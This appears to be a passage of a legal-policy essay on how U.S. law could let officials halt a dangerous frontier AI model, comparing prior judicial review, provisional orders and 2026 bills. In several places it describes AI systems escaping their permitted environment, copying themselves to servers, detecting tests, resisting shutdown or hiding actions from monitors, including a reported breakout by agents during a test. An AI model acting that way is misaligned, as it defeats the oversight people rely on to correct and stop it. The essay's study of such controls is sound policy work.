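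However, her reading of the law would cause trouble in a real AI emergency. She objected to treating AI as a "speculative future threat", but a government that had to wait until the threat was no longer speculative could not stop a dangerous model before it did harm. Congress could meet her objection by writing a new law that names the dangerous capabilities, instead of leaving presidents to find an old law that nearly fits.

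After the June 2026 action against Anthropic, Juan Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that nobody outside the government knew what had made the company's models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes pre-approval of AI models. Yet he thought the White House's informal approach was in some ways worse than a formal licensing system, because a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration at least has to follow an established process and decide on technical grounds. He argued that when criteria are vague and checks are few, an administration needs only a legal tool, such as export controls, to retaliate against a company it dislikes.

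He wants Congress to pass a law that sets clear limits on the power, requires officials to publish their reasons for each restriction, and lets companies and scientists criticise and appeal. Only the limits have to come before an order. Officials could publish their reasons the same day, and an appeal normally comes later. So even a harsh critic of discretionary power does not necessarily want a judge to approve every halt in advance.

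### When AI research counts as speech

American law already requires something like a prior check when the government wants to stop people from publishing. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place, violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. To justify one, the government has to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department study of the Vietnam War.

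In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered whether the United States could classify dangerous AI research, as it does nuclear weapons research. They concluded that enforcing this would probably be a prior restraint, so the government would need hard evidence of the danger. At the time, they could point to no case of AI causing destruction on that scale. Officials can now also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but one company contained that intrusion, and it fell far short of irreparable damage to a nation.

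The government has won a case like this once, in 1979, when a district judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the ban. Judges can evidently approve a restraint in advance when the danger is concrete enough. But the ban failed to keep the information secret, and a ban on publishing an AI training method could fail too.

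The argument protects research much better than models. In the 1990s a court of appeals held that the source code of an encryption program was speech because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas, but it did not extend this to code that only a machine reads. That ruling isn't binding today. Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, as speech, and model weights as closer to instructions for a machine. If they are right, an order forbidding a lab to publish its methods would face the Pentagon Papers test, while an order to switch off a model probably would not. Both authors favour restricting dangerous models and were looking for laws that would survive in court, so they weren't defending AI companies when they concluded that research has strong protection.

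They expect courts to treat a requirement for government approval before release more like a permit system. A permit system that affects speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government has to justify a refusal. That would be hard in an emergency because much of the evidence would still be in the lab's files.

Part of the speech argument holds even if weights are not speech. An administration could halt a model because it disliked the model's political answers and call the problem a safety failure. Londoño thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high for AI because it can produce expressive content. A judge who had to approve the order first could ask whether the alleged danger had anything to do with what the model said.

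### If the law is too slow

Critics of prior checks reply that an official who believes a model is about to escape will not wait for a judge. If the lawful powers are too slow, they argue, the official will act without them, and the checks will only make the action illegal. Truman's lawyers made roughly this argument about the procedure he had bypassed.

The law professor Oren Gross turned this objection into a proposal in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He observed that most writers want either to apply the ordinary law unchanged in a crisis or to build exceptions into it. Gross argued that in some cases officials should instead break the law if they think it necessary to protect the public, but that they must openly admit doing so. The people, directly or through their representatives, would then decide whether to approve the action or hold the official to account, perhaps by requiring compensation.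 Officials would hesitate before acting because they could not know that decision in advance.

For AI, this would let Congress keep strict prior checks without risking everyone's lives when no judge is available. It might also help separate sincere officials from dishonest ones. An official who risks prosecution and the loss of a career to stop a model probably believes it is dangerous, while one with only a grudge has less reason to take that risk.

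Supporters of prior checks reply that Gross's model removes the check when people need it most. The official alone decides whether the danger is grave enough to justify breaking the law, and the public judges later, while it is still frightened and relying largely on the official's account of the facts. In the Japanese internment, for example, Congress endorsed Roosevelt's order within a month, and the government hid contrary evidence even from the Supreme Court. The threat of punishment is also weaker for a president than for other officials, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. And a president who illegally took over an AI lab would have access to some of the world's most capable models while the public was judging the takeover.

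Jackson had rejected the idea of an emergency power outside statute half a century before Gross wrote. Such a power, he said in *Youngstown*, "either has no beginning or it has no end." He preferred that Congress grant powers in advance, for use only in a crisis, so that everyone would know their limits. In 1939 the attorney general had listed ninety-nine such grants. A law passed beforehand causes no delay during the emergency, but it protects against pretext only if the trigger is clear or someone other than the president has to confirm that it has been met.

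Openly breaking the law might not be fast, either. In the Friday case, the lab disputes the report, and its lawyers would say it could ignore an order with no legal basis. If it did, officials would have to persuade a cloud provider to cut the lab off, or send armed agents to a data centre. Reaching a judge by telephone could well be quicker, if the law provided for it.

The historical cases give supporters of prior checks little evidence about an emergency that could become irreversible over a weekend. Truman had known since December that a steel strike was possible, and Roosevelt signed his order more than two months after Pearl Harbor. In both cases the government could have taken a few days for an independent review of the evidence with little harm. If a model is copying itself to new servers, the government may not have a few days.

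## The case for fast temporary orders with review soon after

Supporters of provisional orders would let the government halt a model immediately, without asking a judge, then require it to prove its case over the following days and weeks. They accept that nobody can test an evaluator's report properly in one evening. But after three weeks, they argue, officials have had time to read the logs, and if they still can't show a danger, the lab should be free to switch the model back on.

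Fast orders are already an ordinary part of regulation. As Perez notes, agencies in almost every field can issue stop orders without a court's approval, and courts review them only afterwards. Some of these orders have no end date, such as the one that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months, until regulators had approved a repair. A provisional order, by contrast, has an end date, and extending it gets harder the longer it lasts.

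### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale, developed a theory of temporary emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution*, during the American debate over how to respond to the September 11 attacks. He would let the government detain suspects for a short time after a terrorist attack without the evidence that criminal law normally requires. This might disrupt a second attack and would reassure the public. He worried more about the government being too strong in the long run than too weak in the short run, so most of his proposal is about ending the powers.

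Under Ackerman's proposal, the president could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or for up to two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of legislators voted to continue it, which would extend it for only two or three months. A further two-month extension would require 60% of the vote, the next 70%, and each one after that 80%. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, Ackerman said he was not committed to the exact numbers.

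This reverses the approach of the National Emergencies Act, under which Congress needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency against the president's wishes. Congress could instead end one after about seven months with the votes of 21% of its members. The border emergency that both houses voted against in 2019 would have lapsed at its first vote, and President Trump would have had nothing to veto.

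Ackerman expected the later votes to affect behaviour from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers mildly. Legislators who backed the emergency at first can later oppose it without looking soft on terrorism. But a president who needs more votes also has more reason to hide mistakes, so Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents.

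South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A bare majority can approve an emergency and extend it once, for up to three months, but every later extension needs a 60% vote. Ackerman admired it but thought 60% was too low for a country where one party held almost two-thirds of the seats.

Ackerman's scheme does not transfer easily to AI. He insisted on an actual attack as the trigger because officials cannot invent one, whereas security services always describe threats as serious and a president could always produce a secret report of "clear and present danger". The same rule for AI would make officials wait until a model had done serious harm, which may be too late. A possible compromise is to require an event that outsiders can verify, such as a model leaving its permitted environment, and not just an official's forecast. This is weaker protection than Ackerman wanted, so the later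 stages would need stronger checks against abuse.

He was also writing about attacks that a state would survive. He thought an unrestricted grant of power might be reasonable against a threat to the state's existence. Someone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone could therefore accept his whole argument and still reject time limits. The best answer is that officials will not know on Friday which kind of emergency they are in. If the report is a false alarm or a pretext, or if the halt works, the state will survive and, without a time limit, keep the power it has just used.

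Finally, the votes Ackerman proposes concern a nationwide emergency, whereas an AI order would usually name one lab. Members of Congress are poorly placed to judge an evaluator's report, and a vote every two months on one company's fate would attract heavy lobbying from its rivals. His rules for individual detainees are a better model. A prosecutor would have to bring each detainee before a judge promptly and state the grounds for suspicion on the record, although the detainee could not yet contest them. After 45 to 60 days, the government would need hard evidence. Without it, the government would have to release the detainee and could not use the emergency power on that person again.

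### How much of a hearing, and when

American judges already have a test for how much of a hearing the state owes someone before it acts. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped after deciding that he had recovered. Eldridge argued that officials should have held an evidentiary hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

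1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge would get back pay if he won his appeal. His case depended mostly on written medical reports, which the justices thought fairly reliable, and giving everyone a hearing before stopping benefits would be expensive. The Court had earlier required a hearing before welfare was cut off, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited.

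In the Friday case, the third factor outweighs the others on the first night. The possible harm is enormous, and a hearing would catch few mistakes because neither side has examined the logs. Two weeks later the balance has changed. The lab's customers have begun to leave, experts have read the logs, and, if the halt has worked, the government can attend a hearing without any risk that the model will escape in the meantime. The justices called the possible length of a wrongful deprivation an important factor. The same test therefore supports acting without a hearing on Friday and holding one soon afterwards.

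A lab has a better claim to a hearing beforehand than Eldridge did, because nobody can give it back the customers it loses, and because experts disagree about dangerous AI capabilities much more than doctors do about a routine examination. But a rich company can survive a few weeks without income more easily than a disabled worker can.

But *Mathews* sets only a minimum. People in Eldridge's position waited more than a year between losing their benefits and getting a final decision after a hearing, and the Court allowed that delay. A lab that relied on the Constitution alone might win its case long after its rivals had overtaken it. If Congress wants a hearing within days, it has to write the deadline into the statute.

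### A provisional order, step by step

Suppose Congress has passed such a statute, and the evaluator's report arrives at nine on Friday evening. The deadlines below are only illustrative.

The official named in the statute can halt the model that night if there are reasonable grounds to think it dangerous. A signed report with records of the model's outside connections would meet this low standard of evidence, but an anonymous tip would not. The order can only require the lab to stop running the model and cut its connections. The lab's other models keep running unless the report gives a reason to think they are involved.

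Officials issue the order with written reasons that state what the model did, what harm they fear and why they cannot wait for a judge. Perez would also require every order to set out the conditions for restarting the system and name who may certify that the lab has met them. Otherwise, officials who lose one argument can keep finding new faults.

Writing the reasons down at once commits officials to them before they know what is in the logs. Ackerman wanted detaining officers to do the same, so that detainees could later sue if an officer had made up the grounds because of a personal grudge. An official with a grudge can still pick a plausible reason, but cannot later replace it with a better one.

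The order also has to specify how to stop the model and what to keep. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. A careless shutdown can also be deadly. In Quebec in 2013, firefighters dealing with a locomotive fire on a parked oil train shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, so the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it exploded and killed 47 people.

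Copying a frontier model's weights to preserve evidence is risky, because someone could steal or run the extra copy. The lab could instead keep the weights where they are, under seal, while a court or an outside custodian takes a copy of the logs. The outside copy would prevent both the lab and the government from editing the record unnoticed.

By Tuesday both sides appear before a judge, in private if some of the evidence is secret. The judge has to decide only whether officials had reasonable grounds and whether the danger is still urgent, not whether the model is safe. The state has the burden of proof, which is hard to meet when the lab holds most of the evidence. The statute therefore has to require the lab to hand over its logs, and it has to extend the order by a day for every day the lab refuses. Otherwise a lab with something to hide could wait for the order to expire.

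The state's burden of proof rises from then on. After two weeks, it might have to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. After six weeks, it might need "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between those of ordinary civil and criminal trials. This rewards officials who investigate quickly, and a pretext should become harder to maintain as more people examine the facts.

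A rising burden of proof also depends on evidence accumulating. A model that is switched off produces no new behaviour to study, so the order has to let experts run it in isolation. Even then, they may not be able to establish whether it is dangerous, especially if it can detect that it is being tested. A rising burden would then release some dangerous models, and its supporters should admit that they are accepting some missed emergencies later in exchange for fewer at the start.

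If the state does not meet its burden, or does nothing, the order expires. Officials might put off admitting a mistake for months, and expiry means they don't have to admit one. But Ackerman thought a rigid final date was unwise. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of ninety days and one extension of sixty, after which the emergency must end regardless of conditions in the country. He called this kind of gap between law and reality an "invitation to lawlessness", because a government that still faces a real danger will be tempted to continue the emergency illegally.

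Ordinary criminal law still applies to terrorists after Ackerman's emergency ends, but there may be no law that keeps a dangerous model switched off after a provisional order expires. The order therefore works best as a temporary measure while officials secure a permanent one, such as through a licensing rule or a normal lawsuit, and its time limit should reflect how long that takes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would use a 45-day order.

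Different orders could have different time limits. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, a public order emergency expires after 30 days and a war emergency after 120, unless parliament renews it. An AI statute could allow more time for an order that delays a release than for one that shuts down a product people already depend on.

Once an order has expired, officials cannot issue another on the same facts. They can act again if they find something new.

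### Clocks in existing law

Most of these parts already exist somewhere in American law, though no single statute has them all.

| Power | Who acts first | First check | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining order without notice | A judge who has heard one side | Full hearing at the earliest possible time; the other side can seek to end the order on 2 days' notice | 14 days, plus up to 14 more for good cause |
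| Emergency foreign intelligence surveillance | The attorney general, who informs a judge at once | Application to the court within 7 days | 7 days at most without court approval |
| Emergency order against an aviation certificate | The Federal Aviation Administration | Ruling on whether there was an emergency, within 5 days of a request | Final ruling due within 60 days of the appeal |
| Clearing a mine | An inspector | Operator can seek review within 30 days | Until an inspector finds that the danger is over |
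| Closing a workplace | A federal judge, at the request of the Secretary of Labor | The judge's decision comes first | 5 days if the employer had no notice |

The restraining order has the strictest paperwork requirements. Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint the federal rule in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that irreparable harm will happen before the other side can be heard. The judge must then record the hour of the order, the harm, and the reason for not giving notice. If the applicant fails to press the case at the full hearing, the judge must dissolve the order.

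A private applicant also has to put up money to compensate anyone the order wrongly restrains, but the federal government does not. A halted lab would therefore get no compensation under this rule, however weak the government's case. A judge still has to sign the order, so there is a quick check before it takes effect.

Emergency surveillance law comes closer to letting officials act first. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the attorney general can authorise wiretaps before a court has approved them. The U.S. Code requires the attorney general to reasonably determine that the emergency cannot wait for a court order and that the facts would justify an ordinary order. Congress allowed the judge's decision to come up to a week later but did not lower the evidentiary burden. An AI statute on this model would be stricter on officials than the one in the Friday example, because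 they would need their full case that night and could delay only the judge's approval.

FISA also penalizes the government if it begins surveillance before getting court approval and the court then refuses the application. The government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence. A halt order carries no similar penalty, since a judge can lift it but cannot restore the time the lab has already lost.

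The most useful idea for AI comes from aviation law, which reviews the claim of an emergency separately from the decision itself. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revokes a pilot's or an airline's certificate, an appeal normally suspends the decision. If the FAA declares an emergency, the revocation takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there was an emergency. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying until the board rules on the revocation itself, which it must do within sixty days.

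In the same way, a judge could decide within a week whether a model has to be off now, and leave the harder question of how dangerous it is until later. A lab might win the first ruling and lose the second, because a model can have serious faults that are not about to hurt anyone. Splitting the questions also makes it harder to use an emergency as a pretext, since an official with a general complaint about a lab would have to explain why the order was urgent. AI law is less prepared for this than aviation, however, because the safety board has decades of experience with aircraft and pilots, and no court or agency has comparable experience with frontier models.

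The last two rows of the table come closest to a direct comparison, because both laws protect workers from imminent danger and the same department enforces both. A mine inspector who finds such a danger must immediately order everyone out of the affected area except those needed to fix it. An inspector in an ordinary workplace can only warn the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. Mine inspectors may have more power because gas or a weak roof can kill a whole shift within minutes, and because they know what to look for. The general workplace law covers everything from bakeries to shipyards, so its inspectors face more varied hazards.

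Things might go wrong as quickly with a frontier model as in a mine. But a mine inspector can measure methane, while no instrument can measure misalignment. This is an argument for letting officials act as quickly as a mine inspector, but with temporary orders instead of open-ended ones.

Workplace law has one safeguard that could be added to the faster powers. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to seek a shutdown, a worker at risk can ask a court to order the Secretary to seek one. An AI statute could give the outside evaluator a similar right. This would help when a president is reluctant to act, a problem that none of the other checks in the table addresses.

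### Issuing the same order again

A ban on renewal is easy to evade. In 2010, the Interior Department was able to reissue its blocked drilling moratorium because the court's ruling covered only the measure it named. To prevent this, a judge who lifts a halt order would have to forbid any new order based on the same facts, whatever officials call it.

Ackerman foresaw that the security services might release a detainee and arrest the same person again at the courthouse door, so he would allow a second arrest only under normal criminal law. He also suggested that if a state of emergency lapsed because it failed to win an 80% vote, the vote needed for a new one should start high and fall gradually, at the pace at which it had risen. A new order against the same model could likewise start at the standard of evidence the last one had reached, and return to the low initial standard only after some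 months.

It is still unclear which facts count as new. Frontier models change often and evaluators test them constantly, so an official who wants another order can usually find a fresh result to cite. Labs can exploit the same ambiguity by retraining a halted model slightly and claiming that the order no longer applies. Sending every order concerning a lab to the same judge would help, because that judge would recognise an old argument in new wording. But the higher starting burden probably helps more, because it works even if the judge accepts that the facts are new.

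### Harm before the first hearing

Even a three-day halt can harm a developer. An official could time one for the week of a product launch or a share sale, and a court ruling days later would not restore the lost opportunity. Officials may also use emergency measures more often if provisional powers are available. Ackerman conceded that, once such powers exist, officials may use them in middling crises that ordinary law could handle.

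He proposed compensating every innocent detainee from the budget of the agency that made the arrest, so that officials had a reason to correct their mistakes quickly. A lab could claim its losses in the same way if a judge found the grounds for the order inadequate.

The incentive is harder to get right for AI. Compensation for halting a leading lab's main product could be enormous, and an honest official worried about the agency's budget may put off an order from Friday night until Monday. It would make more sense to pay for honest errors out of general funds and charge the agency only when a judge finds that officials invented or concealed evidence. This would reduce the pressure to end a mistaken order early, but the expiry date already provides some. Compensation also doesn't reassure executives at other labs who saw what happened to a critic of the president, so an official who wanted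 to frighten the industry might consider a three-day halt well worth the money.

### Hearings that change nothing

Ackerman's view of judges is an argument against holding a hearing within days. He put off the full hearing for 45 to 60 days because he expected an earlier one to be useless. He argued that soon after an attack, the security services would be too stretched to present their evidence properly. Judges would know this and give the government the benefit of the doubt, so there would be many hearings but little effective relief.

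A judge asked to switch a possibly catastrophic model back on after three days would feel the same pressure. But an early hearing has some advantages in an AI case. Whether a model left its permitted environment is a narrower question than whether a stranger belongs to a terrorist network, and the judge may be able to settle it from the logs within days. The lab can also send engineers as well as lawyers, whereas the FISA court normally hears only from the government and has refused very few applications.

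If Ackerman is right about judges, most orders will survive their first hearing. That hearing would still force officials to produce their evidence while memories are fresh, and give the lab evidence to challenge at the next one. The design depends more on the later hearings, when the burden of proof rises. A judge who has to find clear and convincing evidence can't simply repeat the ruling from the first week, and has to say what officials have learned since. If judges still defer at that stage, review will do little to limit executive power.

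### Why a takeover does not fit

Temporary orders with later review work only if their effects can be reversed, and letting an order expire does not undo officials' access to a lab's weights. In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a hearing after benefits were cut off largely because a temporary loss of benefits could mostly be repaired. The Court also repeated the settled rule that the state must give people some kind of hearing before it permanently takes their property. The loss of a lab's secrets is permanent from the first day, so the case for hearing the lab first is much stronger.

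Review would also be weaker during a takeover than during a halt. In a halt, the lab and an outside custodian hold evidence that the government doesn't control. Officials running the lab would control the logs, the staff and the model, so a judge would have to assess the emergency using only the evidence they chose to supply.

Officials would also have more reason to prolong a takeover than a halt, because a takeover would let them use the lab's models every day. Ackerman noted that the Roman Republic dealt with this temptation by letting a consul appoint a dictator for six months, but never himself. None of the roughly ninety dictators appointed over three hundred years exceeded that term. If a president could declare an emergency and then run the lab, one person would hold both roles.

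The state can enforce a halt order without taking over the company, which answers supporters of control orders who argue that a halt order is useless if the lab ignores it. After giving judgment, a federal court can already appoint someone else to carry out a specific act that a party refuses to perform, at that party's expense. An AI statute could extend this power to provisional orders, so that a judge could send in an engineer to shut the model down, confirm that it was off and leave.

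## How the AI bills of 2026 divide speed from review

No American statute yet authorizes a provisional order against a frontier model or any other way of halting one. In early December 2026, the government still relies on older laws such as export controls, alongside a White House framework that officials had not published by October. A company cannot show that officials broke rules it has not seen. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

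Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would put a written procedure in place. The FRONTIER Act's main sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, they took its core from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared only seven weeks earlier. The House sent the bill to its energy and science committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 4 December none of the main proposals had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison by the publication Transformer.

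### What counts as an emergency

Section 8 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order can stop all work on the model, cut off certain users, or let the model run only with certain safeguards. Section 8 does not provide for control orders, so the lab's managers stay in charge.

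The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
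- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition comes almost word for word from SB 53, a California law that uses it to decide what developers must disclose. It suits an emergency power less well, because the Secretary could not use section 8 if a model were about to cause a billion dollars of damage in a way not on the list, however certain the danger.

In another respect the trigger is very loose. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, so the definition, read literally, covers a model that poses a material risk today even if nobody expects any harm for a year. This helps an honest Secretary stop a model before it spreads, but a dishonest one could claim that many frontier models pose such a risk. Although a judge might well read "imminent" more strictly, no judge would review the first order until after it was issued.

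The Secretary's power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the bill lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers will need less computing power for the same capability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

Published tests would make the trigger clearer. Officials must apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging these risks before making the finding for a final order, but section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked the Senate to have the government set binding safety standards, arguing that AI companies cannot be trusted to write their own rules. Fixed standards would also protect the companies, because a Secretary who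 halted a model that met them would be expected to explain why.

### Forty-five days on a preliminary determination

A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. Because this takes time to prepare, the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The bill does not specify how much evidence that determination requires. The lab normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger requires immediate action.

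The order takes effect as soon as officials serve it on the lab. It must name the model, describe the conduct that creates the danger, give a preliminary basis, and set out the criteria for lifting the order. By default, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the lab cannot slightly retrain a halted model and call it a new one.

A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. The lab has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The order lapses seven days after that decision, unless the 45 days run out first. If a lab applies the day after it receives the order and the Secretary meets the deadline, the provisional order ends by day 38.

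At the hearing, the Secretary has to show the lab all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. Putting the burden on the state is right in principle, but the bill's definitions do not explain "adequate", and the Secretary both decides the case and chooses any hearing officer who conducts it. The lab may gain more from seeing the evidence than from the ruling, because its engineers are the people most likely to notice if a badly set file permission explains the whole report.

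The deadlines do give the Secretary a reason to hurry. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force and, if the lab has asked for a hearing, only after ruling. A Secretary who delays past day 45 loses the order. The bill also forbids a new provisional order with substantially the same effect unless the facts are materially different.

Those deadlines could hinder an honest Secretary, though, because section 8 does not let the Secretary demand the lab's logs and does not extend the order if the lab is slow to cooperate.

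A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding about the current facts each time. Under Ackerman's scheme each extension would be harder to get than the last, but here the fifth renewal requires no more evidence than the first. Four congressional committees receive a copy of every order within three days and a general report at least twice a year, but Congress never votes on the orders. As under the National Emergencies Act, the executive decides whether to extend its own power. But the lab is better placed than the targets of most national emergencies because it can challenge every renewal in court.

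### No court until the final order

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court has jurisdiction to review, suspend or limit a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the lab has no ordinary way to get a judge to rule on it, even afterwards.

The same gap weakens the ban on repeated orders. The Secretary makes the initial decision on whether the facts are materially different, and a second provisional order would have the same immunity as the first.

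The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. But a lab that believes the Secretary is punishing its chief executive's speech objects to how the Secretary used the power, not to the power itself. A judge might hear the case anyway, because American courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, but the lab's lawyers would first have to argue that the judge could hear it.

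The bar on early review has a sensible purpose. Without it, the lab's lawyers might persuade a judge over the weekend to let the model run again before officials had read any logs. But Congress could prevent that with a bar of about a week.

Once an order is final, the lab can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, an abuse of discretion, or "arbitrary" or "capricious", which is the usual test for decisions by federal agencies. Judges applying this test ask whether officials considered the relevant evidence and explained their decision sensibly, rather than deciding the question afresh.

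That test is deferential, but a court can still use it to reject a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court applied it to an earlier Commerce Secretary, who wanted to add a citizenship question to the census, and found that his stated reason seemed contrived. The justices could tell partly because the case had brought out internal documents that contradicted him. A lab would need similar documents, but under section 8 its lawyers could not ask a court for them until the final order.

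Londoño, the Cato Institute writer who objected to the June action against Anthropic, wanted clear limits, published reasons and a right of appeal. For a final order, the FRONTIER Act requires published reasons, apart from redactions, and lets the lab appeal. An official with a grudge would want a provisional order instead, because the bill doesn't require it to be published or open to appeal outside the department.

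### The only federal route

Federal officials, including the president, could use only section 8 to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8. An order issued outside the section would be unenforceable, and the lab could sue at once. A president who issued one would be defying Congress, so his power would be at its "lowest ebb" under Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case.

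This clause would limit improvisation like the government's in June 2026, when it turned to export controls against Anthropic. But it applies only to actions that officials take on the ground of catastrophic risk. An administration could say that it was restricting a model because foreigners might obtain it, or because the company had broken a contract. For the clause to apply, the lab would then have to prove that officials were really worried about a catastrophe, and it would fail if their true motive was a grudge.

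Exclusivity could also cause a missed emergency, because no other federal agency can step in on the same ground if the Secretary of Commerce hesitates. The July bill stops states from adding new duties for developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It does not mention state halt orders, so a state might still be able to create one. The state could also learn of a danger in time to use the order, because the bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals. The override of state laws has been the bill's most disputed feature since before its introduction. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it net-negative as written because its override was so sweeping.

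### Who warns the Secretary

The Secretary has to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security before making a finding, but does not need that official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, points out that the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, whereas the president appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce with the Senate's consent. An adviser who owes the job to the Secretary is unlikely to object strongly to a finding made on a pretext. The essay also notes that the bill never mentions CAISI, the government's existing centre for testing AI models. A new office without experienced staff would be slow to judge an evaluator's report, which makes both a false alarm and a missed emergency more likely.

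Most warnings would probably come from outside government. Every very large developer (one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Verifiers can see the lab's unredacted records at any time, so they can supply some of the evidence that the Secretary has no power to demand under section 8. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, argued in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with a technology that moves faster than any law.

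The developer chooses its own verifier, so verifiers have a commercial reason not to report models too readily. The bill creates an opposing incentive by requiring officials to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it checks turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct, but this immunity does not cover a lab's losses from a mistaken referral. A verifier that fears being sued might therefore worry more about reporting a safe model than about missing a dangerous one.

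Section 8 does not require the Secretary to act on a referral or even answer it. Congress must be notified within three days when the Secretary issues an order, but section 8 does not require notice when the Secretary declines to issue one. If a president is counting on the lab's success, the Secretary could leave the verifier's report unread.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to build controls for stopping a model before they are needed. It covers companies that offer models developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from such models in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to shut a model down, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. A company without these controls could face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

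The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use the controls after a "covered incident". The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident is any of the following:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage;
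- it conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a system for monitoring it or shutting it down;
- people lose control of it.

This is closer than the FRONTIER Act to Ackerman's view that an actual event should be the trigger, but it protects unevenly against pretext. Ten deaths are hard to fake, but a model that conceals something from a monitor also counts, even if it does no harm, and an official who searched a disliked lab's records might well find an example.

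Incidents during safety testing do not count, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. That exclusion could cause trouble in cases like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI agents broke out during a test. The government would presumably say that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, but a company could disagree.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
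|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | A covered incident that has already happened |
| What officials can stop | Training, release and internal use | Release; possibly internal use; not training |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No end date |
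| Review by officials | Hearing on request, with a decision within 30 days | Appeal within 48 hours, with a decision within 5 days |
| Review by courts | Only after a final order, apart from some constitutional claims | No special timetable |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

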